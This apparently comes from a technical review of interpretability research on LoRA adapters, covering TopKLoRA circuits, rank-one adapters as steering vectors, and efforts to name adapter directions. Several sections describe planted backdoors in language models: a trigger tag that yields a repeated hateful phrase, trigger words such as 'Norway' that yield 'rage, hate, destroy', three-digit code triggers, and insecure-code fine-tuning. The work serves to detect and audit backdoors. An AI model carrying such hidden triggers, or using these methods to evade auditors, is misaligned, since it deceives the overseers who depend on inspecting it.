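*Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) introduces Learned-Basis LoRA, which fixes the space that the adapter writes to. The method first trains an ordinary adapter for a few hundred steps. It then replaces B with UC, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the columns of B, and C is a small matrix. U is frozen, while the rest of the adapter, including C, continues training. Replacing B with UC leaves the adapter's outputs the same apart from small numerical errors.

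Sato and colleagues used the method on two 3-billion-parameter models, adapting the last four target layers. To test how many of the frozen directions matter, they kept only the top two, four or eight in each adapted matrix and resumed training. In all twelve runs, two or four directions did at least as well as eight. On GSM8K, for example, the Qwen model scored 55.5% with two directions, 54.9% with four and 53.5% with eight.

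I would not read much into the exact optimum, because these tests used at most 256 questions, which gives a standard error of about three points.

The finding that a few directions are enough is more robust. Two directions per matrix did roughly as well as eight. But training resumed after the cut, so this shows only that the task needs few write directions, and the original adapter may have used more.

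Removing a single direction from a finished adapter sometimes hurt performance a lot. In the Qwen model, removing one direction in a late attention layer lowered the GSM8K score by 14 points. In the Llama model, removing the most important direction lowered the score by less than one point.

None of this singles out meaningful parts. The write space was already identifiable in ordinary LoRA, and any rotation of U spans the same space. Sato and colleagues tried rotated versions as a control and got mixed results, so they don't claim that their directions are special.

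### TopKLoRA: parts that cannot be mixed

The freedom to choose M exists because nothing happens between A and B. TopKLoRA, the method that Masiak and colleagues propose, puts two nonlinear steps there. For each token, the adapter does the following:

1. It multiplies the input by A to get r numbers, called latents.
2. It applies a ReLU, which sets negative latents to zero.
3. It keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero.
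4. It multiplies the result by B and scales it by α/r, as in ordinary LoRA.

If r is 4, k is 2 and the latents are (3, −2, 1, 5), the ReLU gives (3, 0, 1, 5), and the selection keeps the two largest values, giving (3, 0, 0, 5). Before scaling, the output is three times the first column of B plus five times the fourth. Masiak and colleagues train the whole adapter on the task alone, so unlike an SAE, it does not have to reconstruct activations.

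In the legal and medical example, the ReLU turns two equivalent descriptions of one adapter into different adapters. With the two habits as latents, legal text activates the first and medical text activates the second, so the adapter works as before. With the SVD pieces as latents, medical text gives the second piece a negative value, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the output is (b₁ + b₂)/2 instead of b₂.

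The ReLU also fixes each latent's sign. The top-k step fixes the latents' relative scales, because doubling one latent could push another out of the top k. The only remaining changes that leave the adapter's output the same are reordering the latents and multiplying all of A by one positive number while dividing B by it. Neither changes what any latent responds to or which direction it writes.

The drawback is that the update is no longer a single matrix. Each token gets its own ΔW, of rank at most k, depending on which latents are active, so the adapter can't be merged into the original weights. The method also can't be applied to an ordinary LoRA that has already been trained, so it is useful only to people who control the training.

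### Finding a planted backdoor

Masiak and colleagues tested TopKLoRA on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary instructions marked with a harmless tag, plus 500 copies marked with a trigger tag. The answer to each of these copies was the same hateful phrase, repeated ten times. They placed adapters on one layer, nine consecutive layers or all layers, and trained each arrangement five times.

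The next step was to find a circuit, which here means a set of latents that produces the backdoor. The search compares each triggered prompt with the same prompt without the trigger, and ranks the latents by how much they contribute to the difference. It then tests larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking on 1,000 new triggered prompts. The smallest tested set that passes both of these tests becomes the verified circuit:

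- **Necessity:** with the set switched off, the backdoor never appears.
- **Sufficiency:** with every other latent switched off, the backdoor appears about as often as in the intact model, to within two standard errors.

The researchers ran the same search on ordinary ("dense") LoRA adapters of the same rank, treating each column of B and its matching row of A as a latent. The table gives medians over the five runs, with dense LoRA first and TopKLoRA second in each cell. The third column is a control in which the researchers switched off a random set of latents the same size as the circuit. The last column shows how much of the instruction-following improvement remains after removing the circuit, where 1 means all of it.

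| Model and placement | Circuit, % of adapter | Backdoor rate after random ablation | Instruction-following retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b, one layer | 89.3 / 22.3 | 0.00 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.12 |
| gemma-2-2b, nine layers | 69.4 / 7.4 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.28 / 0.98 |
| gemma-2-2b, all layers | 41.2 / 3.4 | 0.80 / 1.00 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 96.9 / 68.0 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.09 |
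| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 90.7 / 22.7 | 0.00 / 0.92 | 0.32 / 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58.3 / 9.7 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 1.04 / 1.02 |

The nine-layer results are the most impressive. In gemma-2-2b, the TopKLoRA circuit makes up 7.4% of the adapter, and removing it eliminates the backdoor with almost no loss of instruction-following. Removing a random 7.4% leaves the backdoor intact, so the effect depends on the specific part the search found. The dense circuit makes up 69.4% of the adapter, and removing a random 69.4% destroys the backdoor just as well, so it can hardly be called a localised mechanism.

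With only one layer adapted, TopKLoRA does much worse in the two smaller models. The median run loses most of its instruction-following along with the backdoor, although the gemma runs range from keeping none of it to keeping 93%. The third model, Qwen2.5-7B, had no dense baseline, but its TopKLoRA adapters kept their instruction-following even with one layer.

The comparison with dense LoRA needs some care because the search used the raw columns of B and rows of A, which depend on an arbitrary choice of factorisation. Even if the backdoor used only one direction in each 64-dimensional adapter, that direction would typically be a mixture of all 64 latents, and the search would have to include most of them. The large circuits found in dense LoRA therefore show that raw LoRA components are bad units for this kind of analysis, but not that the backdoor is spread over most of the directions in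 ΔW. Running the search on the SVD components of ΔW would be a useful check.

A separate set of gemma runs gives some indication of the ReLU's effect by itself, because with r = 64 and k = 64 the top-k step removes nothing. In the nine-layer arrangement, two of three such runs still had verified circuits, with a median size of 13.7% of the adapter. The setup differed slightly from the main experiment, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 13.7% is much closer to TopKLoRA's 7.4% than to dense LoRA's 69.4%. We would expect this if most of the benefit comes from preventing the latents from mixing.

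### Fixed parts without a unique explanation

To check that the search finds the right latents, Masiak and colleagues also trained adapters with the backdoor in a known location, by letting the triggered examples update only the first few latents of each adapted matrix. When these latents made up 12.5% of the adapter, they contained a median of 98% of the verified circuit. The median fell to 80% when they made up 6.2%, and to around 40% for smaller sets. That is still far above chance, but most of the circuit then consisted of latents that the triggered examples had never trained.

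Keeping all the planted latents and nothing else reproduced the backdoor in only two of eleven models, while keeping smaller subsets chosen from them reproduced it in all eleven. Some of the planted latents evidently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing.

The circuit found also depends on the order in which the search tries to discard latents, which normally starts with the lowest scores. When Masiak and colleagues randomized this order for the single-layer gemma adapters, the search still found circuits that passed both tests, but they were larger, and their latents had a median overlap of only 14% with the original ones. A core of three to nine latents appeared in the results from different orders. So each latent is well defined, but more than one set of latents can correctly be said to implement the backdoor.

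The backdoor was also an easy target. Its trigger was a fixed tag and its response was a fixed phrase. Building the search's pairs of prompts also required knowing the trigger, which an auditor who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't. The largest model had 7 billion parameters. It is not yet known whether the method works for a behaviour as diffuse as flattery or dishonesty.

Even the 7.4% circuit in gemma-2-2b contains about 300 latents, and Masiak and colleagues did not try to work out what any of them means. They can still repair the model by switching off the backdoor, but that isn't enough to understand the update.

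## When a rank-one adapter acts as a steering vector

A rank-one adapter avoids the mixing problem because it has only one part. The next premise is that such a part has a simple effect. If we fold the scaling factor α into b, the adapter adds

Δh = (a·x)b

to the output h of the matrix it adapts, so only the number a·x varies from token to token.

Suppose a·x is 3.9, 4.1 and 4.0 at three tokens. The adapter adds about 4b each time, so we could replace it with the fixed steering vector 4b with little effect. Now suppose a·x is 0, 0 and 8. The adapter adds nothing at the first two tokens and 8b at the third. It works as a gate, so to describe it we have to say which inputs activate it as well as what b does.

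Real adapters can fall anywhere between these limits. One way to place an adapter is to measure the fraction of its mean squared output that its average output accounts for. At rank one, this fraction is (mean of a·x)² divided by the mean of (a·x)², which is 99.96% in the first example and 33% in the second. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) apply the same measure to higher-rank adapters in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*.

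Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, can't separate the two cases. All the non-zero outputs of a rank-one adapter lie along b, so the cosine similarity between any two of them is 1 or −1.

Sometimes the variation in a·x doesn't seem to help. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compared steering vectors with LoRAs of the same size (rank 1 or 2) in image and video generators and found no advantage for the LoRAs.

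### Where the adapter sits

In a transformer layer, only the output projection of attention and the down-projection of the MLP write to the residual stream. If a rank-one adapter sits on either matrix, b is a direction in the stream in most models. If the adapter sits on any other matrix, its output has to pass through frozen parts of the layer before reaching the stream.

In most current models, the MLP turns its input h into

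W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where W_g, W_u and W_d are the gate, up- and down-projection matrices, φ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A rank-one adapter on W_u changes this output by

(a·h) W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ b)

The gate values φ(W_g h) multiply each entry of b separately, and they differ between tokens. If b is (1, 1) and the gate values are (1, 0) at one token and (0, 1) at another, the adapter writes a multiple of the first column of W_d at one token and of the second column at the other. Those columns may point in unrelated directions, even though the update has rank one. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for small changes to all three matrices, in which only the down-projection's term reaches the MLP's output directly.

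In attention, each token forms a query, compares it with the keys of earlier tokens, and uses the resulting weights to average their values. A rank-one update to the query matrix changes the score between tokens i and j in proportion to (a·xᵢ)(b·kⱼ). This draws attention towards tokens whose keys align with b, so the update's effect on the residual stream depends on what those tokens contain. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) points out that adapting only queries and keys leaves the output a weighted average of the original values. *MetaSteer* (2026) treats this dependence on context as an advantage over adding a fixed direction.

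*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* (ICML 2026) proves a theorem about this difference for rank-one updates to linear attention, which omits the softmax function that normally turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Updates to the value or output matrix can shift the residual stream only along one fixed direction, whatever the data, whereas updates to the query or key matrix shift it in a direction that depends on the context.

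For a single attention head, we can check this directly. The output at token i is W_O Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ)vⱼ, where vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. Adding baᵀ to one matrix at a time changes the output as follows:

- **Value matrix:** the shift is W_O b, multiplied by the number Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ)(a·xⱼ).
- **Output matrix:** the shift is b, multiplied by the number a·Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ)vⱼ.
- **Query matrix:** the shift is (a·xᵢ)W_O Σⱼ (b·kⱼ)vⱼ, which can point in a new direction whenever the context changes.

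The theorem fixes the direction of the shift but not its size or sign, so a value or output update can still act as a gate. Restoring the softmax doesn't affect the value and output cases, because the attention weights don't depend on either matrix. Having several heads matters more, because each head has its own attention weights and its own piece of b. A rank-one update to the whole value matrix can therefore write in as many independent directions as there are heads, though a rank-one update to the output matrix still writes in only one direction.

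In the paper's experiments, value and output updates produced exactly rank-one shifts. Query and key updates produced less concentrated shifts and needed larger weight changes to affect behaviour by a comparable amount. When all the attention matrices were trainable, the query and key updates contributed meaningfully, and their effects were not additive with those of the value and output updates.

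Even a constant shift from attention doesn't stay constant through the block, because the MLP takes the shifted stream as input and its output changes by different amounts for different inputs. Gröger and colleagues prove that in a standard block, no change to the attention weights or biases can produce the same non-zero shift at the end of the block for every input.

The places where an adapter acts most directly also seem to be the most useful to train. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) used gradients computed before training to score every entry of B in models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The highest-scoring entries were concentrated in the value, output and down-projection matrices.

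### Out-of-context reasoning from a single layer

The claim that trained adapters act as steering vectors comes largely from research on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model learns something its training examples only imply and uses it in new situations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on four tasks of this kind.

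| Task | Training examples | What the model must do in the test | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky/Safe Behaviour | Always choosing the risky option, or always the safe one | Describe itself as risky or safe | 22 |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a codename | Describe the function | 2 (for 3x + 2) |
| Locations | Distances and directions from a city with a codename | Name the city | 15 (for Tokyo) |
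| Risk Backdoor | Risky choices after a trigger, safe ones otherwise | Report that it has a trigger | None did well |

The adapters had rank 64 and were applied only to MLP matrices. On the first three tasks, an adapter on the down-projection of one well-chosen layer did at least as well as adapters on every layer.

Wang and colleagues then recorded the vectors that each single-layer adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. Almost all of the 780 pairs formed by these 40 vectors had an absolute cosine similarity close to 1. The adapters had rank 64, and random directions in a 64-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

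These adapters therefore wrote along almost a single direction. But the absolute value of a cosine doesn't reflect changes in sign or length, so the result is as compatible with a gate as with a constant vector. The comparison also left out Risk Backdoor, the task that seems most likely to need a gate.

Replacing the adapter with a fixed vector is a better test. Wang and colleagues extracted a direction from the adapter's outputs, set its length to the adapter's average output along that direction, and added it to the original model. On Functions, the extracted vectors also produced out-of-context reasoning, but less of it and less reliably than the adapters did.

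Steering vectors trained from scratch did better, matching or beating the adapters on the first three tasks. For Functions and Locations, however, the researchers added the vector only at the codename's tokens, which in effect builds the gate by hand. For Risky/Safe Behaviour, they added it only at the last token before the answer. These results therefore support the claim that a fixed vector works at chosen tokens, which is weaker than the claim that it works at every token. There is also no single correct vector, since five training runs on the same function gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

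The most surprising result comes from Risk Backdoor, where a single vector, added at the last token of every prompt, made the model take risks when the trigger was present and play safe otherwise. It did so with almost perfect accuracy on new examples in the training format. Neither this model nor the LoRA-tuned one could report the trigger. Since the vector was always the same, the frozen model must have made the behavior depend on the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes the last token's queries so that they pick out the trigger if there is one. Their preliminary evidence is that the trigger stopped working when they restored the original queries at that token in all layers. An adapter that is simple to describe as a vector can thus still have a complicated effect.

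### How a linear adapter can add a constant

A LoRA update only multiplies its input and has no constant term, so it's odd that it can imitate a constant vector. One explanation is that the input contains a nearly constant component. Language models often have outlier directions, along which activations are far larger than in other directions and roughly the same for every input.

Suppose one coordinate of x stays between 95 and 105, while the others are much smaller and vary freely. If a is 0.04 at that coordinate and zero elsewhere, a·x stays between 3.8 and 4.2. Training only has to align a with the outlier coordinate, and b can then be any steering vector. This works whenever the average of a·x is much larger than its spread, even if no single coordinate is huge.

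There is decent evidence that language models have dimensions a rank-one adapter could use to act as a steering vector. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found dimensions with extreme values for most inputs in many modern language models. However, it studied the last layer, while Wang and colleagues' best adapters were at layers 2, 15 and 22.

As a control, Gröger and colleagues gave models rank-8 LoRAs with random weights and measured the cosine between each input's hidden-state shift and the average shift. On 17 standard tasks, the mean cosine was 0.84, compared with 0.91 for trained LoRAs. On nine other behaviours, it was 0.66 for random LoRAs and 0.84 for trained ones. The random adapters had learned nothing, so much of the agreement must come from the model and its inputs. High cosines are therefore weaker evidence for a learned steering vector than they appear.

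Training affects which direction the adapter uses. Gröger and colleagues separately trained a fixed vector for each layer on the same tasks. The average shift from a trained LoRA had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with these vectors, compared with 0.06 for a random LoRA.

None of this shows that trained adapters get their constant from outlier directions. Researchers could test this by comparing the read vectors of trained rank-one adapters with those directions, or by removing the outlier component from each read vector and checking whether the adapter still works.

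### Keeping only the constant part

Gröger and colleagues also tested how much of an adapter's effect is constant, using 18 models and rank-8 LoRAs on every linear projection. At each adapted matrix, they split the adapter's output into its average over inputs and a remainder that varies. The average accounted for 89% of the squared output. When they replaced the adapter's output with this average, the models kept 85% of the gain from fine-tuning on the 17 tasks and 86% on the nine behaviours.

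The opposite test, removing the average, gives less support to the steering-vector account. The models still kept 61% of the gain on the tasks, and 75% and 84% when the average was removed in two other ways. The constant part is nearly sufficient for these tasks, but the varying part can also produce most of the gain. Traits such as answering in French or like a pirate depend more on the constant part, and without it the models kept only 33% of the gain on them.

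The constant part did worst when the model had to learn arbitrary new facts, keeping 64% of the gain on a lookup table that assigned a word to each letter of the alphabet. It also did poorly in Mistral-7B. On the traits and some simple text transformations, that model's adapters kept 47% of their gain with the constant part alone and 18% with the varying part alone, so they seem to need both.

This constant is also narrower than the one in the 3.9, 4.1, 4.0 example, because Gröger and colleagues averaged over different prompts but always at the last token. Those fixed vectors kept 87% of the gain on the traits, compared with only 55% when they averaged over every token in the prompt. The adapters evidently add something different at earlier tokens.

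Adding the same vector at every token didn't limit performance on the 17 tasks. The fixed vectors that Gröger and colleagues trained for each layer reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) had suggested that a fixed vector may limit performance, but that suggestion concerned long mathematical reasoning. Adjusting the vector for each token could matter more there than on these tasks, which are mostly multiple-choice questions and text classification.

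### Extracted vectors that fall short

Extracting a working vector from an adapter often fails. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* describes 20 LoRAs that push Qwen1.5-14B into new behaviours. Only five corresponded to a linear vector that was interpretable and usable for steering. Each adapter covered every block of the model, so its effect could vary considerably with the input.

If a single-layer adapter adds a constant vector, adding that vector to the original model at its natural strength should reproduce the fine-tuned model. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, it did not. The researchers put a LoRA on one layer at a time and trained it on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. To estimate the vector, they ran the original and fine-tuned models on an unrelated task, recorded how the adapted layer's activations differed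 at each token, and averaged the differences that agreed best with the rest.

The averaged vectors produced harmful answers only when multiplied by 150 at layer 21, 35 at layer 31 and 20 at layer 41. When these answers were as harmful as the fine-tuned model's, they were less coherent. At layer 51 the differences were very similar to one another, but neither the adapter nor the extracted vector had much harmful effect.

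The researchers took this to mean that the behaviour needs more than one direction. That may be right, but a gate could also explain the result. If an adapter's output along b is 0.1 on unrelated text and 8 on the questions that draw harmful answers, a vector extracted from the unrelated text will be 80 times too weak. Scaling it up would then steer the model strongly at every token, including those where the adapter does almost nothing, and the answers could easily become less coherent. Measuring the adapter's output on those questions would help distinguish these explanations.

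## Whether the directions of rank-one adapters have nameable meanings

The third premise requires effects that are nameable as well as simple, and a component can have a simple effect that nobody has a word for. Naming is hard to test because researchers name directions in three ways that can disagree. They can collect text that strongly activates a direction. They can describe that text, or have a language model describe it. They can also add the direction to the model's activations, or remove it, and see how the output changes.

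In a rank-one adapter, we can learn about the read direction a from the text that activates it, and about the write direction b from the change in output. Only the training task links the two directions. If an adapter detected recipes and responded by switching to French, "recipes" would describe a but not b.

This mismatch is common among SAE features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) lists the tokens that each feature's output direction promotes and gives the feature two scores. The input score is high if those tokens activate the feature, and the output score is high if amplifying the feature makes the model produce them. Few features scored high on both. One that activated on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. When strongly amplified, it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing a sentence after the word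 "primary".

Two features that activate on the same concept can also have different effects. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) had AI agents look for a feature that represents Portuguese. Some of the features they chose turned the model's answers into fluent Portuguese, while others had no effect on any of six prompts. Written descriptions can be wrong too. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) discusses a feature automatically labeled "references to coffee" that actually activates on the letters "coff". According to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), the best descriptions draw on both the text that activates a feature and the feature's effect on the output.

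### The 448 directions of a reasoning adapter

Ward and colleagues tried to name all 448 directions of their rank-one reasoning adapter. They trained it for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. The number of trainable parameters in the adapter was less than 0.03% of the number of weights in Qwen. The table gives percentage scores on competition maths (AIME'24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond).

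| Model | AIME'24 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.3 | 83.4 | 49.0 |
| Rank-one adapter | 50.0 | 91.0 | 58.1 |
| Full fine-tune | 60.0 | 92.2 | 59.1 |
| Adapter without its attention parts | 36.7 | 90.0 | 51.5 |
| Adapter without its MLP parts | 13.3 | 84.4 | 50.5 |

The adapter recovered 73%, 86% and 90% of the full fine-tune's gain. These percentages are rough because the tests are small. On AIME'24, the adapter solved 15 of the 30 problems and the full fine-tune solved 18. On GPQA-Diamond, their scores differed by two questions out of 198.

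Removing the 192 MLP components reduced performance more than removing the 256 attention components. On AIME'24 and GPQA-Diamond, the two losses add up to more than the whole gain, so the two groups seem to depend on each other. Ward and colleagues also switched off components one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 mattered most, and the adapters on the MLP's gate matrices had the largest average effect.

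gpt-5-mini described each direction and graded its own description. Only 22% of the directions were graded cleanly monosemantic, the top grade, about the same rate as for a sample of the original model's MLP neurons. Ward and colleagues count this as a good result, since other researchers have made practical use of neurons. But neurons are often polysemantic, so forcing each matrix's update into a single direction did not make that direction unusually monosemantic.

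The directions activated more often than neurons on answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the phrases people use when reasoning aloud. Among the examples Ward and colleagues picked out, one direction activated on the word "Wait", another on single-letter variables, and a third on the position numbers in molecule names.

Training an SAE on the 448 numbers at each token, treated as one vector, produced much cleaner units. Of the SAE's roughly 2,000 working features, 62% received the top grade and another 22% were broad but consistent. One feature activates on "Hmm", one on "is" where it defines a mathematical term, and one on the formula for the volume of a sphere.

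However, an SAE feature is a pattern of activity across many components that write at different layers, so its name doesn't describe a single direction of the adapter or any one part of ΔW. The approach also creates more things to inspect. The adapter was supposed to keep the change small, but describing that change cleanly takes roughly 1,200 features. Some of them may reflect the training set more than reasoning, since a feature for the volume of a sphere could come from a handful of the 1,000 problems.

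### Labels that steering did not confirm

All these labels describe when a component is active. Ward and colleagues tested whether the directions also affect the model's output by steering with them, but the results were inconclusive. They report anecdotally that the effects became noticeable only at more than 50 times the normal activation strength, when the model tended to backtrack, writing "Wait" and similar words.

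This doesn't prove the labels wrong. If the fine-tuning effect is spread across 448 components, each may have very little effect alone at its normal strength. Many of them also have no fixed direction to steer with. Only 128 of the 448 are on matrices that write directly to the residual stream, and these don't include the gate adapters, which had the largest average effect.

The "Wait" outputs don't prove the labels right either, because a very large push can affect the output by routes that the model doesn't normally use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested a published SAE feature that activates on people and things the model doesn't know. Pushing the feature far beyond its natural range made the model decline to answer 12 percentage points more often. Setting it to a high but natural value changed the rate by 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

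There is also some reason to think backtracking is easy to trigger in reasoning models. In an earlier project, Ward, Lin and colleagues found that a direction computed from a base model's activations made the fine-tuned reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. Steering with random vectors of the same length would be a sensible control, because if they also produce "Wait", that output isn't evidence for any particular label.

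Che and Li's alternative is to copy a feature's value from an input that shows the behaviour into a matched input that doesn't, and to do the same in reverse. This would be easy with a rank-one adapter, because the value is a single number. A researcher could find a point where the fine-tuned model writes "Wait" and a similar point where it doesn't, and swap the values of a·x. Even the ablations don't test the labels this way. They show that some components affect the model's predictions and scores, but not that removing the "Wait" direction stops the model from writing "Wait".

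Without such a test, a label is a guess about which texts activate the direction, and its grade is weak evidence that the guess is right. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and in many settings the features got automatic interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). Ward and colleagues compared their directions with neurons but not with random read vectors, so we don't know how much of the 22% comes from what the adapter learned.

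A guess about what text activates a direction can be tested on new text. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe about 500 SAE features from the 16 passages that activated each one most strongly. A judge then used the descriptions to predict whether unseen passages activated the feature, and was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it recognised only 37% of the passages that activated a feature weakly, so a label that fits the strongest activations may miss most of the weaker ones.

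Features that seem to track reasoning may only track words associated with it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected the SAE features that best separated reasoning from other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of these features could be activated by inserting a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. A language model constructed other counterexamples for the features that the inserted words didn't activate, and in the end none of the features reliably tracked reasoning. "Activates on Wait" may therefore be an accurate label for one of the adapter's directions, but it doesn't show that the direction is a reasoning signal.

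### Why read directions may mean less than write directions

Ward and colleagues' labels all come from read directions, and there is a reason to expect these to be the less meaningful half of an adapter. For one input x, let g be the gradient of the error with respect to the matrix's output. Leaving out the scaling factor, the gradients for the two vectors are

- for b: (a·x)g
- for a: (b·g)x

Since b starts at zero, a receives no gradient at the first step and only a small one while b is small. But b starts learning immediately, using whatever number the random a produces.

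Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, saw the result in higher-rank adapters for RoBERTa. Training on different tasks from the same random start gave similar A matrices and different B matrices, and the reverse held for training on the same task from different starts. They also found that freezing A at its random starting values hardly hurt performance. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, report the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, where B accounted for nearly all the change in direction. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) proves that A stays almost frozen under plain gradient descent, but people usually train LoRA with Adam, which rescales the gradients.

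If a is still close to its random starting value, a label based on the text that activates it partly describes a random direction. This should be less of a problem at rank one than at higher ranks. A random A with 64 rows passes on 64 numbers, which B can learn to combine as the task requires. At rank one, a passes on only one number, and no choice of b can make that number high for Norway and near zero for Sweden. Training must therefore change a if the adapter has to be selective, but it can leave a nearly unchanged if the adapter only has to add a roughly constant vector, as long as the average of a·x is not too close to zero. Comparing Ward and colleagues' read vectors with their starting values would show which case applies to each component.

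### Backdoors with known answers

A name for a direction is much easier to evaluate when the researchers know the right answer. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM), which writes text that activates a given direction instead of searching for it. The MAEM starts as a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B. They insert a direction into the copy's residual stream at one placeholder token, and the copy writes a short passage. The original model then processes the passage, and the copy's reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the original's layer-42 activations. The training directions came from ordinary text and from SAEs, not from adapters.

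They tested the MAEM on 48 rank-one adapters, each with a planted backdoor. The trigger was a common word in 32 of them and a three-digit code in the other 16. For example, "Norway" triggered the words "rage, hate, destroy", and the code 864 triggered phrases about Sleeping Beauty. The backdoors worked on more than 95% of new prompts containing the trigger and rarely on others.

For each direction, the MAEM generated 16 passages of up to 32 tokens. The table gives the share of passages that contained a word from the right answer. The baseline, corpus search, selected the 16 passages with the highest cosine similarity from 10 million web passages. For the word triggers, the baseline covered only 16 of the 32 adapters.

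| Direction and correct answer | Word triggers: MAEM | Word triggers: corpus search | Codes: MAEM | Codes: corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write direction, payload | 85% | 2% | 21% | 2% |
| Read direction, trigger | 69% | 49% | 0% | 5% |

For 29 of the 32 word-trigger adapters, at least half of the MAEM's passages for the write direction named the payload. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues scored the MAEM's passages against a different adapter's answer, at most 2% matched. The MAEM failed on both directions for only one adapter, which linked "satchel" to glaciers and tundra.

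These scores are upper bounds because the researchers used the correct answer to choose each direction's sign. Flipping the signs of both a and b leaves an adapter unchanged, so they tried both signs and kept the one that scored better. The score for read directions falls from 69% to 43% if they instead choose the sign that best recovers the payload, and to 35% if they pool the passages from both signs. The 35% figure applies to an auditor, who would have two sets of passages and no way to tell in advance which to believe. Pooling could at worst halve the score for write directions, to about 43%, which would still be far above corpus search.

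The MAEM's success with write directions is also odd, because its passages barely activate them. The passages' best cosine similarity with these directions averaged 0.066, about what corpus search achieves for a random direction (0.065). Corpus search did slightly better on the actual write directions, at 0.088, but almost never found the payload. So the MAEM's passages identify the payload without the high similarity that its training rewarded. Checking them against the original model's activations, supposedly the method's main safeguard, would therefore not show that they are right.

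The inserted direction may steer the copy as it steers the original, but steering alone probably doesn't explain why the copy writes the payload. In a separate test with ordinary steering vectors, a judge picked the right concept out of ten from the MAEM's passages 96% of the time, but only 20% of the time from the passages of an untrained copy given the same vectors. Whatever the mechanism, the payload is what the adapter makes the model write, so these names have the confirmation that Ward and colleagues' labels lack.

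### Why the MAEM reads topics but not codes

The read directions of the code adapters must contain a good deal of information about the code, because the adapters responded to only 4.5% of codes chosen as near misses and to almost no other wrong codes. The failure to find the code is therefore more likely due to the MAEM than to the directions. About a quarter of its passages for these directions contained numbers, often in equations or running totals, but none contained the right code.

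The same weakness appears with SAE features. The MAEM failed to activate 12% of features overall, but 40% of those for digits in a particular format and under 2% of those for topics. Many different sentences about Norway will activate a Norway detector, but a detector for 864 needs that exact number.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, found a similar limit with a model trained to describe whole adapters. It could name hidden topics, but it got none of 100 three-digit triggers right on any of five models. They suggest that finding a trigger may be like inverting a hash function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. This comparison seems too pessimistic for a single rank-one adapter, because an auditor who suspected a three-digit code could run all 1,000 through the model and see which gives the most extreme a·x.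 This wouldn't work for a long password, or for an auditor who had no idea what kind of trigger to look for.

The gap on the write side is harder to explain, since the code adapters' payloads are topics too. Counting passages that convey the topic without using its words raises the score only from 21% to 31%. But the two groups differ in their payloads as well as their triggers. The word-trigger adapters produce common single words like "lava", while many of the code adapters produce names and technical phrases, such as "jessica jones" and "margin of error". The training data also differed, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference matters.

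### From planted adapters to ordinary ones

Each of the 48 adapters was trained for one task and changed one matrix, in the layer whose activations the MAEM had learned to match. An ordinary adapter changes many matrices and may teach the model many things at once. In earlier runs with an older reader, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested a harder case, a single rank-16 adapter trained on 17 backdoors. The model learned only seven of them. The reader recovered the triggers for four of the seven and the payloads for two from the adapter's singular directions.

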